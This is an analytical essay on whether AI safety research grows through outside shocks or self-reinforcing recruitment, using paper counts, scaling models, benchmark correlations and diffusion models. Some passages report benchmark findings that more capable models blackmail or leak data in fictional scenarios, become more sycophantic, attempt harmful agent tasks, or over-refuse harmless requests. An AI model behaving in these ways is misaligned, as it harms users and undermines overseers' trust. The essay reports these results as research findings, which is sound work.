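Suppose there are 90,000 academics, with C at 90%, CS at 5%, S at 3% and SL at 10%. Then SR is 0.75%, or 675 people. The post assumed that adjacent academic work was 80% less effective than work aimed directly at the long-term problem, so the 675 academics would equal 135 dedicated researchers, close to the roughly 110 it found in a 2019 review of dedicated work. But the result is very sensitive to SL. If only 1% of present safety work carries over, rather than 10%, the 135 falls to about 14.

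Buck Shlegeris, now at Redwood Research, thought the 80% discount was too small. In the comments, he guessed that the dedicated field did about 70% of the work, weighted by value, which implies a discount of about 93% with the illustrative numbers above. He argued that alignment probably needs focused attention, so people trying to do something else rarely solve its core problems. Another commenter compared the situation to animal welfare, which nobody considers well resourced just because many academics study animals.

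The post also predicted that ordinary academic incentives, such as seeking prestige and following leading researchers, might eventually produce more safety work than the dedicated field. This seems to have happened by number of conference papers, although some authors will have switched from studying image classifiers to studying chatbots without changing specialty.

Researchers' earlier papers would show who switched to AI safety from unrelated subjects. One could then check whether those people had worked with anyone from a safety organization before their first safety paper. Citations are a weaker test, because authors often add them after choosing a topic.

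It would be more convincing to compare a university department that hires a MATS alumnus with a similar department that does not. If ideas spread through personal contact, the number of safety papers by the alumnus's colleagues should rise faster than the number by researchers in the other department. If outside demand is the main cause, both should rise at about the same rate. AI control offers another test, because so few conference papers cover it. If researchers with no link to the field start publishing many papers on control before companies have much commercial use for it, the idea has probably spread from the people who developed it.

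## Do more papers and better scores mean that each researcher achieves more?

Even if AI safety recruits its own people, its growth may not bring increasing returns to scale, where each researcher achieves more as the field gets larger. Safety papers have multiplied faster than safety researchers, and newer AI models do better on many safety tests. But better tools can increase the number of papers, and more capable models can score higher, even if the field's size makes nobody more productive.

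A simple equation separates these effects:

Y = A·N^β

Y is the field's output and N is its headcount. The exponent β measures returns to scale. If β is 1, doubling the headcount doubles output, and if β is greater than 1, it more than doubles output. A stands for everything else that raises productivity, such as better software or more computing power.

If headcount doubles and output triples, anyone who assumes that A stayed the same will solve 3 = 2^β and get β = 1.58, which means strongly increasing returns. But if better tools raised A by 50% over the same period, the right equation is 3 = 1.5 × 2^β, and β is exactly 1. Returns to headcount are then constant, and the tools account for the whole rise in output per researcher.

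In general, ignoring a change in A gives:

estimated β = true β + log(growth in A) / log(growth in N)

Each growth figure is the final value divided by the starting value. The error is larger when headcount grows slowly. If headcount had quadrupled while A rose by 50%, the error would have been 0.29 instead of 0.58.

For AI safety, the naive calculation gives implausible results. Comparing the 15.5-fold growth in safety papers at the three machine learning conferences from 2022 to 2025 with McAleese's headcounts implies a β of 2.5, or 5.8 with the higher 2022 headcount from his later dataset. Changes in A are only part of the problem, because the headcounts leave out most of the people who wrote the papers.

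### Papers and authors in other fields

Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues (2008), in *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields*, avoided this mismatch by counting the authors of the papers themselves. They searched publication databases for six fields and compared the number of papers each year with the number of authors who were new to the field that year. In every field, the data fitted this equation well:

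new papers = C × (new authors)^α

C is a constant, and α plays a similar role to β.

| Field | α | Growth in yearly papers when the number of new authors doubles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quantum computing, after about 1995 | 1.37 | 2.58-fold |
| Carbon nanotubes | 1.32 | 2.50-fold |
| Cosmological inflation | 1.28 | 2.43-fold |
| Cosmic strings | 1.13 | 2.19-fold |
| H5N1 influenza | 0.87 | 1.83-fold |
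| Prions and scrapie | 0.78 | 1.72-fold |

Bettencourt and colleagues interpreted an exponent above 1 as increasing returns and a sign that a field was opening up, but their account of quantum computing suggests that breakthroughs could also produce one. The field's exponent was 1.00 until 1994 or 1995, when new algorithms and experiments showed what quantum computers might do, and 1.37 afterwards. Those breakthroughs would have raised A by giving everyone more to work on. The number of authors was rising at the same time, so in a fit with a constant C, the extra papers would look like an effect of the field's size. Bettencourt and colleagues also concede that the high exponents for quantum computing and nanotubes might reflect "intense funding and media attention."

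Counting only new authors causes a separate problem, because established authors write papers too. Suppose a hypothetical field gains 100 authors in its first year, 200 in its second, 300 in its third and 400 in its fourth. If everyone stays and writes one paper a year, the field publishes 100 papers in the first year and 1,000 in the fourth. Papers grow tenfold while new authors grow fourfold, which gives an exponent of 1.66 although nobody has become more productive. The distortion fades if the number of people joining grows by the same percentage every year for long enough.

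Larger teams can instead lower the exponent, α. If ten biologists who used to write separate papers start writing them together, the number of authors per paper rises and α may fall, even if they get as much done as before. Bettencourt and colleagues also counted every paper equally, whatever its influence. Their exponents describe how publishing changed as fields grew, but they can't show how much more the next researcher would achieve.

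Later estimates are closer to constant returns. *Allometric Scaling in Scientific Fields* (2017) found exponents between papers and authors of 1.07 for mathematics, 1.01 for economics, and 1.03 or 1.09 for physics, depending on the method. The exponents changed little when it analyzed each year separately, and tools that improve over time can't distort a comparison within one year. This is a reason to doubt that size alone makes AI safety researchers much more prolific.

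### AI help with writing and research

Language models have made papers quicker to write since 2023. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online, often before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and used the differences in wording between the originals and the rewrites to build a detector of AI-assisted text. They counted an author as having adopted AI from the first paper that the detector flagged, and compared adopters' output before and after that point with the output of similar authors who hadn't adopted it.

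Adoption was associated with a 36% rise in papers per author on arXiv, which mainly covers physics, mathematics and computer science. The rise was 53% on bioRxiv, a biology repository, and 60% on SSRN, which covers social science and law. Authors with Asian names at Asian institutions gained more (43% to 89%) than authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries (24% to 46%). This suggests that much of the benefit came from help with writing in English.

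An effect of this size is enough to make constant returns look like increasing returns. If headcount doubled under constant returns and everyone's output also rose by 36%, the number of papers would grow 2.7-fold. The estimated β would be 1.45, higher than any exponent in the table above.

Still, writing help can't explain most of the growth in safety papers. On a logarithmic scale, a 36% rise accounts for 11% of the 15.5-fold growth between 2022 and 2025. Even the 89% rise, the largest for any group, would account for only 23%.

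The 36% also may not apply to AI safety, because Kusumegi and colleagues left out papers in core AI subjects to keep the boom in AI research from distorting their results. They also didn't claim to have shown cause and effect. People may start using AI when they have a lot to write, and the detector can identify them as adopters only once they post a paper.

More papers may not mean proportionally more useful results either, and complex writing has become a worse guide to the quality of the research. Among papers without signs of AI help, those with more complex writing were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference, but among AI-assisted papers they were less likely to. Kusumegi and colleagues found the same reversal in review scores at ICLR 2024, one of the three conferences used for the safety paper counts.

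Newer systems can also write code and run experiments, so they may raise A by much more. A small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration.

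The size of the speed-up is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary, puts METR's central estimate at a 1.9-fold speed-up and says the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

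Simpler measures are less reliable. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged about eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021–2024, but AI tends to write longer code, some of it barely useful. Asking staff how much faster they work isn't much more reliable. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a staff survey, and concluded that the survey was little help in judging overall risk. The sample was small, and earlier research had shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. In one experiment, open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

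The Anthropic result probably doesn't apply equally to all safety research. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that most tests of AI researchers use narrow tasks with results that are easy to check. In its study, agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected the results. On this evidence, AI should speed up attacking and testing models more than work on poorly defined problems. A count made up mostly of the faster kinds of research would then exaggerate the whole field's progress.

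This speed-up also came too late to explain most of the growth in safety papers from 2022 to 2025. METR measured an acceleration that began in late 2025, and thought that causes other than AI had probably contributed to the early part. AI research assistants therefore make output from 2026 onwards harder to interpret than earlier output.

### Do safer models mean better safety research?

Paper counts are a poor measure of useful output, and scores on safety benchmarks may be too. These benchmarks are standard sets of questions or tasks that researchers use to measure how safely AI models behave. A more capable model may score higher on them just because it knows more.

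Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) carried out the first large test of this possibility in *Safetywashing*. They gathered the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put the results on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted average that best distinguished the models from one another. This average, which captured 71% of the variation in the results, became each model's capability score.

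Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the same order, and −100% means the reverse order. They considered anything below 40% low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
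| --- | --- | --- |
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating different groups of people alike | 33% |
| GCG | Resisting computer-generated attacks | −28% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |
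| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

About half the benchmarks closely tracked capability. A company could improve its TruthfulQA score by training a larger model and then advertise the result as safety progress, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. In the equation, the larger model raises A. Scores on some other benchmarks could fall even if safety researchers were doing excellent work, because models became more sycophantic and learned more about weapons as they became more capable.

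You can't tell which kind a benchmark is from its subject. Calibration, for example, is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. One common measure of calibration error had a 20% correlation with accuracy, while another popular measure, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation. The Brier score combines calibration error with a second term that shrinks as a model gets more answers right.

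A commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the forum post that presented these results, pointed out that newer models are more capable but have usually also had more safety work, so safety research might have caused some of the correlation. One of the paper's authors agreed that the correlations don't establish cause and effect, but defended them as a starting point for predicting which problems will persist as models improve. The author thought the method made most sense for comparing models that had similar training or even belonged to the same family.

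*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) tests how well models apply abstract human rights to people's lives. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability, but its average score for avoiding harm was 0.09 lower. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.61 higher than Gemini 3 Flash on capability but only 0.11 higher on avoiding harm.

Other recent results differ on how strong the link is. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' general capability and their tendency to avoid dangerous actions. It measured capability with the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, which Ren and colleagues had tested as an alignment benchmark, so researchers don't agree on which scores measure safety. *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long computer tasks, found that stronger models were generally safer, especially proprietary ones. It left out runs in which the agent failed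 to carry out the task, so weak models weren't counted as safe just because they were unable to do harm.

Some benchmarks do give that credit. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) audited four safety benchmarks for AI agents, using up to 22 models. On AgentHarm, which asks agents to carry out harmful tasks, a model that tries and fails counts as safe. The small Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 directly comparable models, but on another benchmark, R-Judge, it recognized only 4% of harmless records as harmless. R-Judge's main score is also flawed, because answering "unsafe" to every question beats five of the 21 models tested.

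Wang and colleagues also compared models' general knowledge with their behavior. More knowledgeable models were better at customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but more likely to blackmail people or leak information in fictional scenarios (−0.44 between knowledge and safety). The second correlation weakened to −0.16 after the panel grew to 40 models. Earlier, two of the safety benchmarks had seemed to conflict, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models. With 18 models the correlation was 0.02, which shows how easily studies of a handful of models can find patterns that aren't real.

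One safety score can also improve at the expense of another. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 192 models on eight benchmarks and found that no single "safety ability" could summarize the results. One factor explained 47% of the variation between models, while three factors (strictness in refusing requests, truthfulness, and handling harm that depends on context) explained 77%. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A developer could therefore raise a model's score for refusing harmful requests by making it refuse more requests of all kinds.

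Scores seem most strongly linked to capability where a benchmark tests knowledge, and less strongly or consistently where it tests behavior. Ren and colleagues suggested this distinction but warned against relying on it without measurement. Rising scores on behavioral tests are therefore somewhat better evidence of safety progress than rising scores on knowledge tests, but they still don't show how much is due to the field's size and how much to better research tools.

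### Which measures are harder to inflate?

Measuring safety's growth by its share of papers removes the effect of any boost that all researchers receive. If AI lets everyone publish 36% more, the number of safety papers rises by 36% but their share stays the same. The share could still mislead if safety researchers adopted AI tools sooner than others, which seems plausible since they study those tools.

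Dividing credit for each paper among its authors adjusts for growing teams. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), a study of 1,178 safety and reliability papers, gave OpenAI credit for half a paper if it employed two of the four authors. This reduced the total number of papers across the companies and universities studied by about two-fifths. Applied to individuals, the same method would stop a field from looking more productive just because people put their names on more of each other's papers. It assumes that every author contributed equally, which is often wrong.

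Citations come closer to measuring whether other researchers found a paper useful, but they also rise for outside reasons. In *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined 106,622 papers from leading AI conferences between 2000 and 2024 and found that academic impact increased and ideas spread faster across the five subfields they studied. A fair measure would therefore compare each safety paper with other AI papers from the same year. Even then, an organization's fame could affect how often its papers are cited. Strauss and colleagues found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety and reliability work than any of the six universities they tracked. The companies' research may be better, or it may attract attention because they make widely used models.

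Researchers could remove the effect of better models by applying the best safety methods from 2022, 2024 and 2026 to separate copies of one open model and running the same tests on each. Any difference in safety would come from the methods. Ren and colleagues discuss holding the model constant but warn that researchers have often ignored such rules in later work. They prefer benchmarks that control for capability by design. A fixed model also can't reveal dangers that appear only in more capable ones, and newer methods may not work on it. This test doesn't remove the effect of AI help with research either, since an AI assistant may have helped to develop the 2026 method.

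Researchers can also subtract the improvement that greater capability would predict. Suppose a safety score rises from 60 to 75 between two generations of models, and the pattern among earlier models suggests that 12 of those points come from greater capability. That leaves three points for safety research. But if safety work helped make the earlier models safer, the 12 points include some of its effect, and three is an underestimate. The result also depends on how researchers measure capability. Wang and colleagues, for example, adjusted for general knowledge and acknowledged that their measure might miss the ability to act as an agent.

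Even a well-controlled test measures safety only on its own tasks. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and recommended stronger links to established theories of risk, including better estimates of probability. Benchmarks also leave out most policy and governance work, which employs about 45% of the people in McAleese's 2025 count. Those people produce things like standards and advice to governments, and a good safety standard might prevent more harm than hundreds of papers.

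## Can a growth curve alone show which cause is at work?

Researchers who tried to infer causes from growth curves for new drugs, financial markets and online videos found that very different causes can produce the same curve. They also found that several common mistakes make growth look more self-reinforcing than it is. These problems matter for AI safety because most of the evidence on its growth consists of yearly counts of people and papers. A sudden jump in those counts suggests an outside event, and smooth acceleration suggests that members are recruiting one another, but neither pattern is enough to establish the cause.

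### The reflection problem

Members of a group may behave alike because they influence one another or because they share a cause. The sociologist Max Weber's example of a shared cause was rain that makes people on a street all put up umbrellas. It is hard to tell the two explanations apart using only data on how people behave, and this is part of what Manski (1993), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, called the reflection problem. A group's average behavior reflects what its members do, so the average and the members' behavior move together even if nobody pays attention to anyone else.

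A simple version of Manski's model shows the problem:

behavior = β × group average + γ × personal trait

Here β is the strength of the group's influence and γ is the effect of the trait. In an example with two university departments, the behavior could be the percentage of each person's research that concerns safety, and the trait could be how closely their usual subject relates to chatbots. Everyone in the image department scores 1 on the trait and everyone in the language department scores 3. The departments average 10% and 30% safety research, respectively.

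If colleagues have no influence (β = 0), a γ of 10 explains both averages. If they have a strong influence (β = 0.5), a γ of 5 explains them equally well, since 0.5 × 10 + 5 × 1 = 10 and 0.5 × 30 + 5 × 3 = 30. Collecting the same data from more departments like these wouldn't show which explanation is right.

Departments with a mix of people would help, because researchers could find the effect of the trait by comparing colleagues within a department. But Manski showed in a 1991 working paper that researchers must already know who belongs to whose group, since they can't infer it from data on behavior. They must also assume that the departments don't differ in other ways that matter. Manski thought this was why economists and sociologists could go on holding opposite views about social influence.

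A growth curve for a whole field is even less informative, because it covers only one group.

### The Bass model

The best-known model of how new products spread comes from Frank Bass (1969). Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, survey the model and its many extensions. Its basic equation is:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

F is the fraction of potential adopters who have adopted. The constant p is the rate at which the rest adopt regardless of what others have done, and q measures the influence of earlier adopters.

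Suppose p is 0.01 and q is 0.4 a year. At first, the remaining people adopt at a rate of 1% a year. Once a quarter of the population has adopted, the rate is 11%, and earlier adopters account for 10 of those 11 points. New adoptions peak after (ln q − ln p)/(p + q) = 9 years and then decline, because few people are left to adopt. In a research field, F would be the fraction of suitable researchers who have taken up the subject.

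The model separates outside influence from imitation only if we assume that p stays constant. If adopters influenced nobody, but advertising increased so that outside influence always equaled 0.01 + 0.4F, the curve would be identical, just as the curves for fields A and B were.

Outside influence doesn't need to track adoption this closely to produce an S-shaped curve. Van den Bulte and Lilien (2001), in *Medical Innovation Revisited*, give the example of a product whose price falls steadily. If the highest price each person will pay follows a bell curve, total adoption follows an S-curve without any imitation. The number of AI safety researchers could follow an S-curve in the same way if AI models improve steadily, each researcher switches to safety once the models are capable enough to alarm them, and that level of capability follows a bell curve across researchers.

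### Tetracycline and its advertising

Van den Bulte and Lilien's article is mainly about a famous case in which researchers probably mistook marketing for imitation. In *Medical Innovation* (1966), James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel studied how the antibiotic tetracycline spread among 125 doctors in four small Illinois cities after its launch in November 1953. The book became a standard example of social contagion, in which people adopt something because others around them have. But neither the book nor later analyses of its data had accounted for marketing. Lederle, the first company to sell the drug, had budgeted for 105 mailings to every doctor in the United States in the first year.

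Van den Bulte and Lilien had usable data on 121 of the doctors over 17 months, including when each one first prescribed the drug. The doctors had also named colleagues they discussed medicine with or sought advice from. For each month, the researchers estimated how a doctor's odds of starting to prescribe tetracycline depended on age, reading habits and other characteristics, and on how many of those colleagues already prescribed it.

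Without marketing in the model, contagion was statistically significant under all four ways of measuring colleagues' influence. The odds of adopting were two to three times as high for doctors with the most exposure to adopters as for doctors with none. Van den Bulte and Lilien then added the number of advertising pages in three medical publications, giving less weight to older advertisements. Contagion was no longer significant in any version, and in two of them the estimate was slightly negative.

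This doesn't prove that colleagues had no influence. Lederle's advertising and doctors' exposure to adopters rose together, with correlations of about 0.7 to 0.8, so their effects are hard to separate. Comparing doctors within the same month gives better evidence, because they all faced the same amount of advertising. Van den Bulte and Lilien noted that in their analysis and two earlier ones, doctors with more exposure to adopters were not significantly more likely to adopt that month. Contagion should have made them more likely to adopt, although a study of 121 doctors could miss a modest effect.

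The doctors' accounts suggest that both causes might have mattered at different stages. About half named company sales representatives as their first source of information about the drug, and only 10% named colleagues. But colleagues were the most common final source before adoption, at 28%, compared with 5% for sales representatives. Van den Bulte and Lilien acknowledged that a model that treats awareness and persuasion as one step could miss a moderate effect of colleagues. Such a model could also miss the effect of friends in AI safety if news stories alarm people and friends then persuade them to apply for a course.

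Marketing does not always account for apparent contagion either. *The Role of Targeted Communication and Contagion in Product Adoption*, a study of doctors in Manhattan, still found contagion after controlling for time, individual salespeople and other marketing.

### Fitting a curve before it levels off

Even when the Bass model is correct, fitting it to an unfinished curve can exaggerate imitation. Van den Bulte and Lilien tested this with real and simulated data in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* (1997). In conditions typical of marketing studies, the estimates of p (outside influence) and of the eventual number of adopters could each be 20% too low, while the estimate of q (imitation) could be 30% too high. If the true values were 0.01 for p and 0.4 for q, errors of that size would give estimates of 0.008 and 0.52. Imitation would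 then seem 65 times as strong as outside influence, instead of 40 times.

Until a curve levels off, it contains too little information to determine p, q and the final total, so many combinations of the three fit it almost equally well. The estimated final total is often close to the latest observed total, and a lower estimate tends to go with a higher q. In data on 12 innovations, each 10% increase in the observed number of adopters lowered the estimate of q by about 10% and raised the estimate of p by about 15%.

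Analysts can't correct for this by subtracting a standard amount, because *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates* found that the estimates can drift in the opposite direction when the true curve is skewed differently. For AI safety, the main paper counts have only six to eight yearly data points, and safety's share of papers was still rising when the counts ended.

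### Hawkes processes and a changing baseline

Another approach uses the timing of individual events, such as people joining a field. In a Hawkes process, each event temporarily raises the chance of further ones:

λ(t) = μ + n × Σ h(t − tᵢ)

λ(t) is the expected rate of events at time t. The baseline rate μ is the number of events per month that outside causes produce. The sum covers all earlier events, at times tᵢ, and the function h spreads each one's influence over the following period. The branching ratio n is the average number of further events that one event directly triggers.

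If n is 0.8, each outside arrival directly triggers 0.8 others on average, those trigger 0.64 more, and so on. The total, including the first, is 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5, so with a steady baseline 80% of all arrivals are triggered by earlier ones. If n is above 1, activity can keep growing after the outside arrivals stop. Langrené and colleagues explain that the Bass model can be written as a Hawkes process in which each adopter permanently raises the adoption rate of everyone who hasn't yet adopted.

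The estimate of n depends heavily on assumptions about the baseline. Filimonov and Sornette (2013), in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, generated artificial events with a true n of 0.5 and changed the baseline halfway through. A model that assumed a constant baseline estimated n at 0.9 when the two baselines differed by 40%, and at 1 when they differed by 60%.

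Artificial price changes gave an even more misleading result. No event triggered any other, so the true n was zero, but the average number of events varied from day to day, as it had in a real futures market. The constant-baseline model estimated n to be close to 1 for almost the whole period from 1998 to 2012, and it passed a standard test of how well it fitted the data.

The mistake arises because events bunch together in busy periods, and a model with a constant baseline can account for the bunching only by raising n. Suppose donors pay for 10 new safety jobs a month in one year and 30 a month in the next, and nobody in the field recruits anyone. The model would attribute many of the second year's arrivals to earlier ones.

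Reporting events in batches can cause the same error. Filimonov and Sornette simulated independent events reported in one-second batches, as on an exchange. When they spread each batch over too short an interval, the estimate of n rose from zero to about 0.86. Conference papers also appear in batches, a few times a year, so an analyst should use the date each paper first went online.

Data that start too late instead bias the estimate of n downward, because people whose recruiters joined before the first observation look like outside arrivals.

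Newer methods can allow for changes in the baseline. *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes* (Sornette, 2026) tests whether a temporary rise in n or a temporary rise in outside arrivals fits the data better. In simulations where only outside arrivals surged, the method wrongly detected a period of self-reinforcing growth less than 1% of the time.

It needs information about delays, though. If there is no change in the baseline and an event's influence fades exponentially, the growth rate γ and the average delay τ between an event and those it triggers give the branching ratio:

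n = 1 + γτ

Suppose the number of people joining a field grows at a continuous rate of 25% a year, entirely through recruitment. Then n is 1.25 if newcomers take an average of one year to bring in others and 2 if they take four years, but the growth curve is the same in both cases.

Sornette also found that the test works best when this delay is clearly different from the time over which outside conditions change. AI safety is a difficult case because people can take one to three years to train and publish, and the outside drivers have changed over similar periods.

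Sornette's main real-world example, the 2015 outbreak of the disease MERS in South Korea, shows another danger of relying on totals. People infected during the main hospital outbreak infected an average of about 3.9 others, but those who fell ill from May 28 onwards infected fewer than one on average. New cases still kept rising for a while because people infected earlier were developing symptoms. Similarly, AI safety's headcount could keep rising for a year or more after its members had stopped bringing in enough newcomers to sustain it.

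### What happens before and after a peak

For short bursts of activity, the shape of the curve is more informative. Crane and Sornette (2008), in *Robust dynamic classes revealed by measuring the response function*, studied nearly five million YouTube videos over eight months. About 90% had little activity or varied randomly. The other 10%, around 500,000 videos, had bursts of views that died away in a regular pattern, with views t days after the peak proportional to 1/t^p. (This p is unrelated to the one in the Bass model.)

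Crane and Sornette used a Hawkes process to predict three classes of burst. They sorted the videos by the share of total views that came on the busiest day, and found a different typical exponent in each group:

| Class | Before the peak | Share of views on the busiest day | Decay exponent, p | Views on day 10 as a share of day 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outside shock, little sharing | Almost no rise | 80% or more | 1.4 | 4% |
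| Outside shock, much sharing | Almost no rise | 20–80% | 0.6 | 25% |
| Word of mouth | Gradual rise | 20% or less | 0.2 | 63% |

The model predicts exponents of 1 + θ, 1 − θ and 1 − 2θ, where θ describes how long people wait before acting. A θ of about 0.4 gives all three values in the table. Crane and Sornette also tested the model by grouping videos by how quickly views fell after the peak, then looking at the views before it. Videos with an exponent near 0.2 had a much larger rise before the peak than the others, as the model predicted.

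A burst can have both causes, as in the middle row, where an outside event starts it and sharing then keeps it going. In this scheme, the onset mainly shows what started the burst, and the decay shows how much people passed it on.

A gradual rise doesn't always come from word of mouth, however. Crane and Sornette illustrated such a rise with searches for a Harry Potter film, which grew before its release. People knew the release date in advance, and the studio presumably advertised more as it approached, which could produce the same rise even if nobody discussed the film.

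The scheme could classify a burst of attention, such as the reaction to Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026, if someone had daily figures for views or searches. It can't yet classify the growth in safety papers, because their number has not peaked and so there is no decay to measure. Any later decline might also be slow for reasons unrelated to recruitment, since people with permanent jobs or unfinished doctorates don't leave as soon as interest fades.

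### What the slowdown from 2023 to 2025 could mean

Silva and Oduro counted 3.6 times as many safety papers in 2024 as in 2023, but only 2.2 times as many in 2025 as in 2024. They didn't fit a growth model to these figures. The slowdown could mean that the shock of ChatGPT was fading, or that safety research was spreading from researcher to researcher and fewer remained who hadn't taken it up.

Growth slowed only in percentage terms. The yearly increase in safety papers rose from 420 in 2024 to 702 in 2025, partly because the conferences grew. Safety's share of all papers, which adjusts for the conferences' growth, rose by almost the same amount each year, from 1.5% to 4.0% and then to 6.4%. Even a constant outside push would make percentage growth fall this way.

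I fitted three simple models to the shares for 2023, 2024 and 2025. In the first row of the table, all the growth comes from an outside push that weakens by about 6% a year. In the second, safety research spreads only through imitation, up to a ceiling of 7.6% of papers. In the third, self-reinforcing growth of 59% a year continues without limit, and an outside shock adds 1.6 percentage points in 2024 only.

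| Explanation | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 forecast | 2027 forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fading outside push | 1.5% | 4.0% | 6.4% | 8.6% | 10.7% |
| Self-limiting spread | 1.5% | 4.0% | 6.4% | 7.3% | 7.6% |
| Steady spread plus a one-year shock | 1.5% | 4.0% | 6.4% | 10.1% | 16.1% |

All three fit perfectly, but that isn't evidence for any of them, because each has three adjustable numbers and there are only three data points. They attribute the growth to completely different causes, and their forecasts for 2027 range from 7.6% to 16.1%. The ceiling in the second row is also suspiciously close to the latest observation, as Van den Bulte and Lilien would expect from a curve fitted before growth has finished.

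Later data will rule out some versions of these explanations without settling the cause. In the separate count of papers at leading machine learning conferences, safety's share was 8.3% in 2026, before NeurIPS. That is above the ceiling in the second row, but the two counts cover different conferences and use separate classifications. A supporter of the self-limiting explanation could also argue that the ceiling has risen because more researchers now work on chatbots.

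The years before 2023 are more informative. Safety's share grew by an average of about 45% a year from 2020 to 2023, then by 168% in 2024. In a Bass model with constant p, q and ceiling, the percentage growth of F can only fall over time, so this acceleration is strong evidence against the simplest account, that the same steady process of imitation has driven growth since 2020.

Something must have changed, and the timing makes ChatGPT an obvious candidate, but the curve doesn't show what the change was. ChatGPT might have pushed researchers into safety directly or enlarged the pool of people with suitable skills. It might also have made existing members more persuasive, in which case part of the jump would be self-reinforcing growth that an outside event had sped up.

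### What data would separate the causes

A proper test needs monthly data on individual researchers, including those who never took up safety. Van den Bulte and Lilien's study is a good template. In AI safety, the equivalent of a first prescription would be a researcher's first safety paper, dated by when it went online, or first safety job. Earlier papers would show who had worked with whom. The analysis would then estimate, for each month:

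log-odds of joining = month effect + personal traits + β × share of collaborators who have already joined

The month effect absorbs anything that affects all researchers equally in a given month, such as a new model or a wave of news stories. A positive β would mean that, in the same month, people with more collaborators in AI safety were more likely to join. With monthly data, analysts can also check who joined first and separate events such as the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which yearly totals often combine.

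A positive β could still be misleading, because people tend to work with others like themselves. Researchers who study language models probably have more collaborators in AI safety, and ChatGPT probably affected them more than it affected researchers who study robots. The analysis would therefore need detailed information on what each person studied before, and separate month effects for each subject. Unrecorded similarities, such as a shared worry about AI, could still bias β.

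The test could also miss some self-reinforcing growth. If a safety researcher's article persuades people throughout machine learning, the month effect will absorb its influence, and the article will look like an outside event. Analysts could reduce this problem by recording major publications and talks by members of the field separately from model releases and government announcements.

Manski lists two other sources of evidence on social influence: asking people why they acted and randomly assigning them to groups. New researchers could report in surveys who or what first interested them in safety, who persuaded them to apply, and whether they would have joined anyway. If the answers reliably identified everyone's recruiter, even a small field would provide enough data. With 400 members, about the size of the field in 2022, and a true branching ratio near 1, the margin of error would be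 roughly 0.1 either way. The margin would be wider if a few people did most of the recruiting. Members would also need several years to bring in others before anyone could count their recruits.

Random assignment would give more reliable answers. A fellowship with more good applicants than places could choose among equally rated applicants by lottery. Researchers could then follow the previous collaborators of the lottery's winners and losers. If more of the winners' collaborators later started working on AI safety, the difference would be evidence of self-reinforcing growth, because new models and news stories would have affected both groups alike.

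## What do comparison fields and setbacks reveal?

Most outside drivers affect several research fields at once. If AI safety grew much faster than a similar field that faced the same drivers, those drivers can't be the whole explanation. Setbacks provide another test, because a field that keeps growing after it loses a major backer did not depend on that backer alone.

### How to compare two fields

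Difference-in-differences compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group over the same period. Suppose safety's share of papers rises from 1% to 4% after an event, while an unaffected field's share rises from 2% to 3%. The estimated effect is (4 − 1) − (3 − 2) = 2 percentage points. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that would have raised both shares by the same amount.

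An analyst who thinks common causes raise both shares by the same percentage would instead divide safety's growth factor by the other field's. Safety's share quadrupled and the other field's grew to 1.5 times its starting level, so the ratio is about 2.7. The choice of method matters most when one field starts out much smaller than the other.

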